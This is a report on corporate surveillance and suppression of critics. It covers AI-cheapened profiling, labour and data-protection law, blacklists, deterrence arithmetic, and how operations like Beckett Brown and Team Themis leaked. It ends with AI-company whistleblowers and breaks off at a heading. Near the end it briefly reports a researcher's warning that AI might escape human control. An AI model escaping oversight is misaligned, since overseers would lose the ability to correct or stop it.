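When information about critics is cheap to gather, it most directly makes suppressing them cheap if the company controls something they need. Once a construction company or an arena operator knows a critic's name, refusing them a job or a seat costs almost nothing. A large employer in a small town, or a platform where people earn their living, could do the same to thousands of critics.

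Other ways of acting against critics remain expensive. Energy Transfer's dispute with Greenpeace has involved years of litigation, and eBay's harassment of the Steiners took a team of people and ended in a costly settlement. If it costs even $10,000 to start a lawsuit, suing 5,000 critics would cost $50 million, compared with at most $20,000 to identify them. The company would still have to pick a few targets, but it could compare 5,000 profiles to find the ten most influential critics, or the ten least able to afford a lawyer.

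Acting against more people also makes discovery more likely. Suppose each person who receives a deceptive message has an independent one in 1,000 chance of recognising it and tracing it to the company. With ten targets, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 per cent. With 5,000 targets, it is over 99 per cent. A company that wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to keep such operations small, however little each message costs. Reading public posts doesn't carry this risk, because it leaves the critic nothing to discover.

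#### The same tools in critics' hands

Critics can use AI to protect themselves. Heiding and colleagues also tested whether a model could recognise phishing emails, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, detected 97.25 per cent of them without flagging any legitimate emails. If each of a group's 15 members received ten tailored messages, and people clicked on a tenth of those they saw, the group could expect about 15 clicks without a filter. A filter with that detection rate would let through about four messages, leaving roughly a one in three chance that somebody clicks. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the university experiment, recommends planning on the assumption that some accounts will eventually be compromised.

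Disguising what one writes is harder. Wen and Li tested several ways of protecting 143 interviews whose subjects at least one AI set-up had identified. Removing names of people, places and organisations reduced the average identification rate only from 75 to 62 per cent. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34 per cent, but a worker reporting a dangerous scaffold could not do this safely, because a complaint that names the wrong site is useless to an inspector and easy for the company to deny. Wen and Li also trained a model to find and remove the most revealing phrases. This reduced the rate to 35 per cent, but those phrases may include the facts that make a complaint worth investigating.

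Reporters and regulators can also use AI to search company records. At two minutes per document, one person would need 50,000 hours to read the roughly 1.5 million documents in the case against Amit Forlit, which would cost $2.5 million at $50 an hour. If a model could do a first pass for one cent a document, that pass would cost $15,000. A local newspaper could perhaps afford that, but it would first have to get the documents. Critics publish their complaints, while a company keeps its memos on its own servers, so cheaper reading helps the company more than its critics until somebody leaks the memos or a court orders their release.

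## Law as a limit on surveillance

Legal limits on surveillance mattered less when watching a critic was very expensive. Now that it is cheaper, the law has to prevent some of the surveillance that the expense used to prevent. How well it can do this depends on who the critic is and where they live. An American warehouse worker who wants a union can complain to a federal agency if the company spies on her. But a resident campaigning against the same warehouse usually has no claim unless the company hacked, eavesdropped or used some other illegal method.

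### Spying on workers

Section 8(a)(1) of the US National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees who organise or act together over their working conditions. Spying on union activity breaks this rule whether the employer does it openly or in secret. *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (Abruzzo, 2022), a memo by the labour board's general counsel, or chief prosecutor, collects rulings on newer technology. One employer searched footage from its existing break-room security cameras to see who was handing out union leaflets, and that purpose made the search illegal. Another broke the law by deliberately monitoring union supporters' Facebook posts.

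An employer can also break the law without watching anybody, by creating an "impression of surveillance". The board considers whether reasonable employees would assume from what the employer said that it was watching their union activities. In a 2017 case, an employer told staff that voice-activated security cameras were monitoring such activity. Whether the cameras could do so doesn't matter under this test, so the test is useful for software that workers cannot inspect.

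The act covers most private-sector employees, but not supervisors, farm workers or independent contractors. Anyone can file a charge, but only the general counsel can bring the case before the board, and workers cannot sue under the act. The board cannot impose fines, but it can order an employer to stop the illegal conduct, post a notice of workers' rights, and rehire anyone it dismissed, with back pay. An employer that spied on a union but dismissed nobody may therefore have to do little more than post the notice.

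#### Reporting what the spying cost

The Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959 requires companies to report what they spend on gathering information about employees or unions during a labour dispute. The consultants they hire must file reports too, and the public can read them. According to Abruzzo, employers' reportable spending includes the time staff take to install surveillance equipment, run it and analyse the results. Wilfully failing to report is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

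This rule fairly directly addresses the kind of work the Pinkerton agency did in the 1930s, but it has two weaknesses. Companies need not report information they gather solely for a court case or similar proceeding, which gives them a reason to route the work through a law firm. The Labor Department also relies on the labour board's findings when it enforces the rule, so a company whose spying never reached the board is unlikely to face enforcement. No federal law requires an oil company to report what it spends on surveillance of Greenpeace.

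### Forbidden methods

American law protects campaigners and journalists mainly by banning particular ways of getting information. The four rules below protect everyone, including workers.

| Rule | What someone must prove | Who can act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act (1968) | The defendant intentionally intercepted a call, conversation or message, and nobody taking part had agreed | Prosecutors and the people overheard | Up to five years in prison; a court can award $10,000 without proof of loss |
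| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) | The defendant intentionally got into a computer or account without permission | Prosecutors, and usually only victims who lost at least $5,000 in a year | Up to five years in prison for a first offence committed for financial gain; compensation |
| Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act (2006) | The defendant knowingly obtained phone records by deceit, or bought them knowing that someone else had | Prosecutors | Up to ten years in prison |
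| Intrusion, a privacy claim that most states recognise | The defendant intentionally pried into private matters in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive | The person affected | Damages set by the court |

Congress passed the phone records law within months of the Hewlett-Packard scandal, in which investigators had posed as customers to learn whom directors and reporters were calling. The law banned that practice and very little else. A company looking for a reporter's source could still try to buy location data from a broker to see which of its directors had been in the same café as the reporter. According to Just Security, a US military command bought location data gathered from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict such purchases by government agencies, but not by companies. The Senate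 did not take it up.

The Wiretap Act does little against infiltrators. Federal law lets people record a conversation they are taking part in, unless they do so to commit a crime or civil wrong, and a spy at a meeting is a participant. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. A company whose AI persona had joined a private online group could similarly argue that it was a participant. No general American law forbids joining a campaign group under a false name. The group would have to prove some other wrong, such as theft or trespass, and Greenpeace's failed suit over its stolen rubbish shows how difficult that can be.

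#### Public information

None of these rules does much to stop a company from collecting what critics say in public. A company called hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles in bulk to tell employers which of their staff were likely to leave. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought this probably did not break the computer crime law, because anyone could read the pages. LinkedIn later won on separate grounds, because hiQ had breached the site's terms of use. Such a claim helps a website that objects to the copying, but not the people whose profiles are copied.

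Privacy claims have a similar limit. When Ralph Nader sued General Motors, New York's highest court held that his privacy claim did not cover anything the company could have learned by ordinary observation. A claim for publicising private facts fails if the facts were already public or the company keeps its file to itself. A company that buys location data, copies ten years of posts and has a model summarise them may therefore commit no wrong at any step, even though the combined material reveals far more about the person than any single post.

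A good reason to leave public information free to collect is that reporters and campaigners compile files on executives in the same way that companies compile files on critics. An executive who wanted to stop them could use a law against keeping notes on people's public statements. Lawmakers could more safely restrict what a company does with a file, such as using it to refuse someone a job.

### Blacklists

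After regulators seized Ian Kerr's card index of construction workers, Britain introduced *The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010*, which made it unlawful to compile, use, sell or supply a "prohibited list". A list is prohibited if it contains details of union members or people who take part in union activities and was compiled so that employers or employment agencies could discriminate against them.

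Workers can complain to an employment tribunal about their employer, or about a company that refused to hire them. An employer that bought information from a supplier is liable if it knew, or should have known, that the supplier was breaking the rules. This would have made it harder for Kerr's clients to say they had only made a telephone call. If the facts suggest a breach and there is no other explanation, the employer has to prove it did nothing wrong. That helps workers a great deal, since the employer holds nearly all the records. According to theHRDIRECTOR's *Regulations prohibiting blacklists to come into force in 2010*, the minimum award is £5,000, though a tribunal can reduce it, and individuals and unions can also go to court.

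In 2019 supervisors at Ryanair's British bases listed the pilots who had gone on strike, and the airline used the combined list to take away their discounted travel. In January 2025 the Court of Appeal held in the pilots' case that Britain's blacklisting rules protect people who join a strike their union has called, even if the union made mistakes in organising the ballot. Brittenden and Carr, two barristers who represented the pilots, point out in *The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* that a worker has no control over the ballot and may not know whether the union ran it properly. An earlier ruling in the case, described in Lewis Silkin's *New judgment further restricts employers' scope for responding to industrial action*, established that a company cannot escape the rules by compiling its list abroad.

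The rules cover a list only if somebody compiled it in order to discriminate, a gap that matters more as companies adopt AI. If software ranks job applicants by how likely they are to cause delays, and its lowest scores go mostly to union activists, the company has a blacklist that nobody set out to make. The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers extend the ban to lists that someone uses to discriminate, whatever their original purpose. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that the government gave a list compiled by AI as an example. Ministers have had this power since February 2026, but by late November they had not begun the necessary consultation. The new rules are due in April 2027.

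Even then, the blacklisting rules will protect only people connected with unions. Kerr also kept files on environmental activists. A company that compiled such files today would not break the blacklisting rules, though it could still break data protection law.

### Secret files

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost any organisation that keeps information about identifiable people in Europe. Britain kept a similar law after leaving the EU. A company needs a legal ground to hold the information, must normally tell those people that it holds it, and must give them a copy if they ask. It faces stricter limits on information about political opinions and union membership. Anyone affected can complain to a regulator for free or sue for compensation. The regulator can fine a company without proving that anyone was harmed. For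 the most serious breaches, the fine can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of the company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

#### The Monsanto fine

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, applied this law to Monsanto's file on its critics and possible allies. The agricultural company depended on the weedkiller glyphosate for much of its business and wanted the European Union to renew the weedkiller's approval. Its public relations firm, Fleishman-Hillard, compiled the file, which covered more than 200 politicians, journalists, activists, scientists and farmers. According to BDK Advokati's *CNIL refuses to let Monsanto off the hook*, a law firm's account of the decision, the file scored each person from 1 to 5 for influence, credibility and support for Monsanto. It also had space for comments on, for example, whom they worked with and what they had published. Adam, in *CNIL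 fines Monsanto Company, July 26th 2021*, adds that the scores covered six subjects, including pesticides, food and health.

The people in the file learned of it in 2019, after French journalists revealed its existence. Seven of them complained, and in July 2021 the CNIL fined Monsanto €400,000. By then the German company Bayer owned Monsanto.

Monsanto said that the information was public, that people in such a debate could expect to be in a file like this, and that it had never used the file. The CNIL held that none of this excused the company from telling people they were in the file. It could easily have done so, since the file contained their contact details. Monsanto also said that it had last changed the file in 2017, before the GDPR applied, but the CNIL treated keeping the file as enough to bring it under the law.

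Monsanto blamed Fleishman-Hillard too, saying that the firm had designed the file on its own. The CNIL read the two companies' emails and found that Monsanto had set the purpose, made specific requests and received progress reports. It therefore held Monsanto responsible, even though Fleishman-Hillard had done the work. Holding a client responsible is much harder under criminal law. American prosecutors trying to establish who ordered the hacking of Exxon's critics would have to prove what each party in the chain knew, whereas the CNIL only had to show who decided what the file was for.

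The decision did not forbid files on critics. International Business Times' *France Fines Monsanto for Illegally Running Watch Lists* reported the regulator's view that such lists are not in themselves illegal, provided the people on them could reasonably expect to be there. Monsanto's offences were keeping the file secret and not having a proper contract with its supplier. A company that sent 200 letters notifying the people listed could probably have kept a similar file. But those people would have learned that they were being scored, and some would have asked to see their scores or objected.

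The GDPR is harder to enforce against a company that has no office in Europe. The French regulator, the CNIL, fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and imposed a further €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because the company had not responded to its order. Clearview had built its database by copying photographs of faces from the internet, so a client could use it to identify people at a protest.

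### Lawsuits meant to silence critics

Most American states have laws against lawsuits that punish people for speaking about public matters. Under California's law, one of the strongest, a critic sued by a company can ask a judge to dismiss the case early. The company must then show it has a realistic chance of winning. Discovery normally stops while the judge decides, and if the company loses, it pays the critic's legal fees. The critic does not have to prove the company meant to silence anyone.

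This protection depends on where the company sues. There is no equivalent federal law, and North Dakota had none when Energy Transfer sued Greenpeace there. The laws also mainly protect people whom a company has sued. OpenAI did not sue the nonprofits it subpoenaed, so they had no case to ask a judge to dismiss. They had to rely on the ordinary rules against unduly burdensome subpoenas, which require the recipient to object and perhaps hire a lawyer.

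The European Union adopted its own law against abusive lawsuits in 2024 and gave member states until May 2026 to put it into effect. The law covers civil cases with a cross-border element. It lets judges dismiss unfounded claims early and penalise companies that bring abusive claims. It also lets people in the EU seek compensation in their home courts for abusive suits brought against them outside the EU. Greenpeace International is relying on this idea in its Dutch case against Energy Transfer.

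### Rules for automated monitoring

#### The American labour board's memo

To decide whether an employer has spied on workers, the labour board usually considers whether the employer did something out of the ordinary to observe them. This test works badly when an employer records everyone all day, because constant recording becomes ordinary. A warehouse that tracks every worker's movements will learn who talks to the union organiser without doing anything out of the ordinary.

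In her October 2022 memo, Abruzzo said she would ask the board to presume that an employer had broken the law if its monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to stop a reasonable employee from organising. The employer could answer that it had a legitimate need it could not meet in a less harmful way, and the board would weigh that need against the employees' rights. Even an employer that won would normally have to tell staff what technology it used, why, and how it used the information. The proposal covered the pace of work as well as cameras, because employees whom an algorithm keeps constantly busy may never have a chance to discuss a union.

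The proposal never became law. On 14 February 2025 Abruzzo's acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo along with more than two dozen others. He gave the growing backlog of cases as the reason in *Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda* (Cowen, 2025), writing that "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing". The backlog was real, though MacDonald and Carter, in *Acting NLRB General Counsel Rescinds Controversial Memoranda*, also read the withdrawals as a sign that he planned to change course on some of the most disputed questions. The earlier rulings on break-room footage and Facebook posts still stand, because the memo had only described them, but workers lost a prosecutor who intended to argue that monitoring everybody can be as harmful as spying on a few.

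#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025, and three of the bans could protect critics. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use AI to build a face recognition database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. The Act also bans using biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to deduce an individual's political opinions or union membership. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

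These bans are narrower than they sound. They prohibit a system that guesses from someone's face whether they belong to a union, but not one that makes the same guess from their emails, which are much better evidence. The GDPR covers both. Another ban, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. This ban addresses a wider problem, but it also prohibits one easy way of humiliating a critic.

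The act also sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that recruits workers or monitors and evaluates their behaviour. An employer will have to tell workers and their representatives before it uses such a system, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep its logs. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act and they will now apply from 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. Until then, European workers will have to rely mainly on data protection law and national employment law. Campaigners gain little from the workplace duties, because a company that profiles outside critics from their posts is not managing workers.

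#### American states and Britain

Some American states have partly filled the gap left by federal law. Since 2022, New York has required private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor email, phone calls or internet use. An employer that has given notice can monitor as much as before, and the maximum penalty for breaking the law is $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for a third. California gives residents, including employees, the right to see much of the information a large company holds on them, but not information that was already public. From January 2027, companies must also comply with the state's rules on automated decisions about matters such as hiring and dismissal. A stronger bill would have required a person to review an AI system's decision to discipline or dismiss someone, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

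Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and lets people sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. It protects protesters as well as employees. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under this law by agreeing not to sell access to its face database to most private companies nationwide. The settlement probably did more than any federal rule to stop companies from identifying American protesters, and it came about because people could sue without waiting for a regulator.

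The British Department for Business and Trade's *Workplace monitoring technologies consultation* refers to a government plan to require employers to negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology. It also says that ministers want Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, a goal that long negotiations could hinder.

### How large a penalty has to be

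A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in 1968. If *p* is the chance that the company will have to pay a penalty, *S* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule instead of obeying it, the penalty deters only if

*p* × *S* > *G*

The table compares some penalties and settlements with the sales of the companies involved.

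| Company | Penalty or settlement | Annual sales | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | $425,000 to Ralph Nader, 1970 | $19 billion | 12 minutes |
| Hewlett-Packard | $14.5 million to California over phone records, 2006 | $92 billion | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| EDF | €1.5 million fine over hacking, 2011; overturned on appeal | €65 billion | 12 minutes, had it stood |
| Monsanto (Bayer) | €400,000 fine, 2021 | €44 billion | 5 minutes |
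| eBay | $3 million criminal penalty, 2024 | $10 billion | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| eBay | $46.15 million to the Steiners, 2026 | $10 billion | 40 hours |

None of these companies had to pay even 1 per cent of a year's sales. Sales are a crude measure, since a company keeps only part of them as profit, and the table leaves out lawyers' fees and bad publicity. The largest payment went to two people who sued, which is a good argument for letting victims sue.

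Enforcement Tracker's *Monsanto Company* ranks Monsanto's fine 268th of 3,050 recorded fines, so it was not unusually small by the standards of data protection law. Yet in December of the same year, the CNIL fined an internet company €150 million for making it too hard to refuse cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. Some difference is reasonable because cookies affect far more people than one lobbying file, but that fine was 375 times as large.

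Monsanto's offence was mostly secrecy, so *G* is what it gained by not telling people about the file. Suppose this was worth €1 million to its lobbying campaign. Even if the company had been certain of the €400,000 fine, it would have profited. But the maximum fine for a company with Bayer's sales was about €1.8 billion, and even a one in 1,000 chance of paying that much would have given it reason to send the letters notifying people. The law therefore allowed a large enough penalty, though a regulator has to keep fines proportionate and could hardly have charged the maximum for a list of 200 people.

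In practice the chance of a penalty is low. The CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) reports 83 sanctions in 2025, in a country with millions of businesses. Employee monitoring was among the main subjects. Only 198 of the 3,213 people on Kerr's cards, about 6 per cent, at first found out that they were listed. If the 2010 rules had already applied and each of the 198 had won the minimum £5,000, the construction companies would have paid an average of £308 per person listed. A company that thought an organiser had a one in 100 chance of causing a £100,000 delay would expect to save £1,000 by turning them away. The minimum award would deter it only if at least one in five blacklisted workers found out and won.

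As surveillance gets cheaper, penalties have to rise to have the same deterrent effect. Suppose it is worth $50,000 to a company to know where a critic goes for four weeks. Bankston and Soltani calculated that tracking by a team of agents on foot would cost $168,000, so the company would not do it even if it were legal. They put the cost of using a GPS device at $240, which would leave the company with a gain of almost $50,000. If secret tracking is illegal but the company has only a 5 per cent chance of being penalised, the penalty has to be about $1 million to deter it.

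Prison can deter employees in a way that a corporate fine cannot, because a company cannot serve the sentence for them. eBay could easily afford to pay $3 million, but its head of security, Jim Baugh, lost years of freedom for a harassment campaign that brought him no comparable benefit. A security manager who knows the personal risk may refuse an order even if it would be profitable for the company. The threat of prison works only if a person gives or carries out the order.

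### Rules about methods and rules about harm

The wiretap, computer crime and phone records laws mainly prohibit particular methods of getting information. Such rules are clear, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show that a critic lost a job or fell silent. But a company can obey them by getting the same information another way, and AI offers many other ways. To find a reporter's source, a company might have a model compare the reporter's articles with the writing styles of everyone who had seen the leaked information, without deceiving anyone or contacting a phone company. The AI Act's recent ban on guessing union membership from faces has the same weakness.

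American labour law and Britain's blacklisting rules depend more on what the company does to people, or meant to do, so they adapt better to new technology. It makes no difference whether an employer finds the union's supporters with a detective, a card index or a model. Their weakness is that breaches are hard to prove. A worker has to connect a lost job with a list she has probably never seen, and an employer whose software ranks thousands of applicants can truthfully say that nobody looked at her union record. Britain deals with part of this problem by requiring the employer to disprove a breach once the facts suggest one, and Abruzzo's proposal would have done something similar for monitoring in the United States.

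The GDPR applies whatever technology a company uses and whether or not anyone is harmed. Its most useful requirement is that companies tell people about the files they keep on them, which gives those people a chance to bring claims under other laws. This would be the most valuable rule for the United States to copy to protect campaigners, although an American version would need an exemption for journalism like those in European countries.

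An American company would break labour law if it had an AI agent read public posts and name the ten employees most likely to start a union, then moved them to different shifts to keep them apart. The law forbids employers to isolate union supporters to stop them organising, even if the agent did not hack, eavesdrop or lie to anyone. If the agent instead named the ten most effective campaigners against the company's new data center, and the company quietly persuaded their funders to drop them, it would probably break no law as long as it made no threats and everything it told the funders was true.

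## Leaks, whistleblowers and public exposure

A company that can lawfully persuade funders to drop its critics may still hesitate if it expects the story to reach a newspaper. Exposure also matters when an operation is illegal, because regulators and courts can't punish an operation they don't know about.

### Why secrets get out

Operations against critics used to need many people, and any one of them could reveal the operation. An employee could refuse the work and tell somebody why. An executive might boast about it, partners might quarrel over money, and someone facing prison might confess. Anyone with access to the paperwork could keep a copy.

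Beckett Brown International, the security firm that searched Greenpeace's rubbish, had 22 employees in 1998. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing the firm's work, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98²², or about 36 per cent. For an operation with 100 people, it would be about 87 per cent. In practice, the chances are not independent, because colleagues share an employer, a confidentiality agreement and often a low opinion of the target. A firm that recruits mostly former Secret Service officers may keep secrets better than expected for its size.

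### How the known cases came to light

The table sorts 17 covert operations by what first brought them to public attention. It leaves out ordinary disputes before the American labour board and surveillance that companies carried out openly, such as Madison Square Garden's ban on lawyers.

| What exposed the operation | Operations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inside | Beckett Brown; Hewlett-Packard's phone records; TigerSwan | 3 |
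| Targets or reporters who noticed it | General Motors and Ralph Nader; the Clean Clothes Campaign's false volunteer; Hakluyt's freelance spy | 3 |
| A hacked archive | Stratfor; HBGary Federal; Madison Square Garden's file on activists | 3 |
| A police inquiry | EDF; eBay | 2 |
| Material that reached journalists from an unnamed source | Group 4 at Newbury; Monsanto's file | 2 |
| Subpoenas | The labour spies of the 1930s | 1 |
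| A regulator's raid | The British construction blacklist | 1 |
| Technical research | Dark Basin | 1 |
| A civil court case | McDonald's and London Greenpeace | 1 |

The insider at Hewlett-Packard was Thomas Perkins, a director who resigned over the search for the boardroom leak and then pressed the company to disclose how it had obtained the phone records. Another insider, Alan Wainwright, helped to bring about the raid on the construction blacklist. He was a former manager in the industry who had gone public about the list, and the *Guardian* article that alerted the regulator drew on his account. In total, four of the 17 operations, or 24 per cent, came to light because an insider spoke out. If both unnamed sources were also insiders, the share rises to 35 per cent.

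In some other cases, insiders spoke only after somebody else had found the operation. Labour spies testified to the Senate, one of McDonald's agents gave evidence for the campaigners, EDF's hacker confessed, and members of eBay's security team pleaded guilty. Including these, insiders either revealed the operation or supplied important proof in about half of the cases.

These shares don't measure how likely an operation is to leak, because the table leaves out undiscovered operations, and an operation that nobody inside was willing to betray is less likely to be discovered.

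### John Dodd's boxes

Beckett Brown's records became public because its only investor, John Dodd, fell out with the people running it. Dodd met Richard Beckett in 1994 and eventually put about $700,000 into the firm. *Black Ops, Green Groups*, James Ridgeway's 2008 investigation for Mother Jones, describes most of what followed.

In 1998 David Queen, a senior vice-president at the firm and former federal prosecutor, warned in a memo that searching rubbish might break laws on trespass and trade secrets, and recommended asking an outside lawyer. The searches continued, and the memo was among the papers that Ridgeway later saw.

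The firm collapsed in 2001 amid arguments about money. Dodd heard that people were shredding documents, went to the offices one weekend and took away scores of boxes. He then sued five of his former colleagues for fraud, accusing them of paying themselves generously while misleading him about the accounts. He says his lawyers encouraged him not to raise the spying. He lost in 2005 after a month-long trial, and estimates that he spent more than $1 million on legal fees.

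Dodd did not start contacting the firm's targets and showing them its records until then. He said he felt terrible about how the firm had used his money. He was also angry, and Tim Ward, one of the men he had sued, accused him of trying to "besmirch" the people involved. Readers should therefore treat Dodd's recollections with some caution, but much of Ridgeway's story rests on invoices, surveillance reports and emails that the firm's staff wrote while it was still in business.

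Ruskin notes that more than 40 years earlier, in March 1966, Ridgeway was the first to report that private detectives were following Ralph Nader. Greenpeace did not know that Beckett Brown had been spying on it. Its campaigner Mark Floegel told the NZ Herald that when someone rang to say Ridgeway would be asking for a comment, he did not know what the caller was talking about. By then about eight years had passed since the searches.

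The boxes exposed much more than the work on Greenpeace. Ruskin describes records showing that a Maryland nursing home paid the firm about $50,000 over a year, while an undercover operative attended meetings of residents' relatives who were complaining about the care. The home's managers received descriptions of the relatives, along with their car registration numbers. Probably none of this would have come out if Dodd had reached the offices a few days later.

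### The plans for the Chamber of Commerce's lawyers

In October 2010, the law firm Hunton & Williams, which represented the US Chamber of Commerce, approached the data analysis company Palantir about gathering intelligence on a client's opponents. Unions and left-leaning groups were accusing the Chamber, a powerful business lobby, of using foreign money in American elections. Palantir brought in two other contractors, Berico Technologies and HBGary Federal, and the three called themselves Team Themis.

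*ChamberLeaks Timeline* (Johnson, 2011) reconstructs the project from the contractors' emails. Johnson wrote for ThinkProgress, one of the targets, and calls the project a conspiracy. But Palantir and Berico confirmed that their employees' emails were genuine, according to *Government contractors targeted Chamber of Commerce’s critics* (Los Angeles Times, 2011).

A report that Berico sent to two of the lawyers suggested planting a false document in the hope that the Chamber's critics would publish it. The Chamber could then prove the document was false and make the critics look dishonest. The report also proposed inventing two insiders at the activist groups and using them to discredit the groups. Aaron Barr, HBGary Federal's chief executive, was collecting information about critics from social media. He had already tried this on the law firm, gathering details about the family of one of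 its lawyers, John Woods. Woods warned that a senior colleague "might freak out" if he saw how much personal information Barr could find.

The contractors talked about charging $2 million a month, the figure Ruskin gives, but the proposal they sent on 23 November asked for $200,000 for the first month and $2 million in total for the next six. They began work in January, thinking they had a deal. On 3 February 2011 Hunton & Williams told them it would pay nothing until they had helped persuade the Chamber to buy the service, and Berico agreed to prepare a demonstration for 14 February.

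The demonstration apparently never took place, because Barr had boasted to the *Financial Times* that he had identified the leaders of Anonymous, a loose group of activist hackers. The newspaper published the story on 4 February. Anonymous broke into HBGary's email and released about 70,000 messages, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

The Chamber said it had known nothing about the proposals and that nobody had paid the contractors on its behalf. The emails are consistent with its statement about payment but are less clear about what it knew. The lawyers and contractors mentioned contacts with the Chamber, but the message of 3 February implies that it had not yet agreed to anything. The Los Angeles Times found no evidence that the contractors planted a document or invented an insider.

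Johnson lists 19 people at the law firm and the three contractors who sent or received the emails. Not all of them saw the worst proposals, but there is no sign that any of them warned the targets. Berico's chief executive, Guy Filippelli, said two junior analysts had known about the tactics and had not told their superiors. If each of the 19 had a 2 per cent chance of speaking out, there was a 68 per cent chance that none would, so a plan can involve many people and still come to light only through an outsider.

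### Stratfor's emails

Anonymous also broke into Stratfor, a Texas intelligence firm, in December 2011. Two months later WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing more than five million of the firm's emails. The emails suggest that the chemical company Dow had hired Stratfor and another firm to monitor campaigners for the victims of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. Chemistry World's *Hacked emails indicate Dow hired intelligence companies to monitor Bhopal victims groups* reports that the work included gathering news stories and tracking the campaigners' activities and travel. Coca-Cola, worried about protests at the Vancouver Winter Olympics, asked Stratfor in 2009 about the animal rights group PETA, according to Fortune (2012).

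This was much milder than the plans for the Chamber's lawyers, and much of it was probably lawful. Dow did not confirm what it had bought, but said large companies often have to protect their staff and sites. Stratfor said some of the emails might be forged or altered. It called the theft "deplorable", IndustryWeek reported. Stratfor had good reason to object, because the hackers also took the credit card details of thousands of subscribers who had nothing to do with Dow. Jeremy Hammond, one of the hackers, received a ten-year prison sentence.

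Hacking exposed as many of the 17 operations as insiders did directly, but critics can't rely on it because it is a crime, it harms bystanders, and hackers choose their targets for their own reasons. Anonymous attacked HBGary because of Barr's boast and found the plans to target the Chamber's critics by accident.

### What publicity changed

Ruskin thinks companies that spy on nonprofits typically suffer nothing worse than bad press when they are caught. This was largely true of Beckett Brown's clients. Greenpeace's lawsuits failed. When Ridgeway's article appeared, Dodd was still waiting for Congress to invite him to testify. The Washington police officer who had searched Greenpeace's rubbish was still on the force in 2013.

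The consequences of the HBGary leak fell mostly on the contractors. Palantir's chief executive apologised to the targets, and the company put a 26-year-old engineer on leave. Palantir and Berico cut ties with HBGary Federal, and Barr resigned. Later that year he was in charge of cybersecurity at another government contractor, according to *The Return of Aaron Barr*, an article by the watchdog group POGO. An ethics complaint against three of the law firm's partners was still pending, and House committees had declined to investigate.

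Hewlett-Packard and Beckett Brown both collected records of other people's phone calls, but Hewlett-Packard's exposure had far greater consequences, including board resignations and a new federal law. Hewlett-Packard's targets were well connected, and the evidence led directly to executives who were still in their jobs. Beckett Brown had closed years before its files came out, and its clients could say that they had never authorised anything improper.

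General Motors was in a similar position in 1966, because the senators who had heard Nader's evidence could summon the company's president to explain. Publicity seems to hurt a company most when it reaches someone with the power to demand answers while the people responsible are still there to give them. Vivid details also make publicity more damaging, because a jury or a newspaper reader can easily picture a box of live cockroaches but would find it harder to get angry about a spreadsheet of public posts.

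Publicity does little harm to a firm when it reveals services that customers want. The emails showed potential clients that Stratfor could monitor activists for large companies. RANE bought Stratfor in 2020 and, as Boguslaw reported, now offers intelligence on hostility to technology companies.

Only two of the 17 exposures led directly to a new national law against what the company had done. The laws were the American ban on obtaining phone records by deceit and the British rules on blacklists. Both came after official investigations as well as press reports.

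### Critics inside AI companies

Outsiders know little about how AI companies test their most capable systems, so they rely heavily on employees to tell them when something is wrong. Such warnings can have an effect. In September 2026 American lawmakers called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher said publicly that AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). But employees who speak out may lose their jobs, valuable shares, or both.

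#### OpenAI's departure terms

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so the public could not easily tell whether former employees who did not criticise OpenAI were satisfied with it or had signed the agreement.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's terms, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and told former employees it would not enforce them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Even if that is true, the threat of losing shares could have kept people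 quiet.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

#### The dismissals of October 2026

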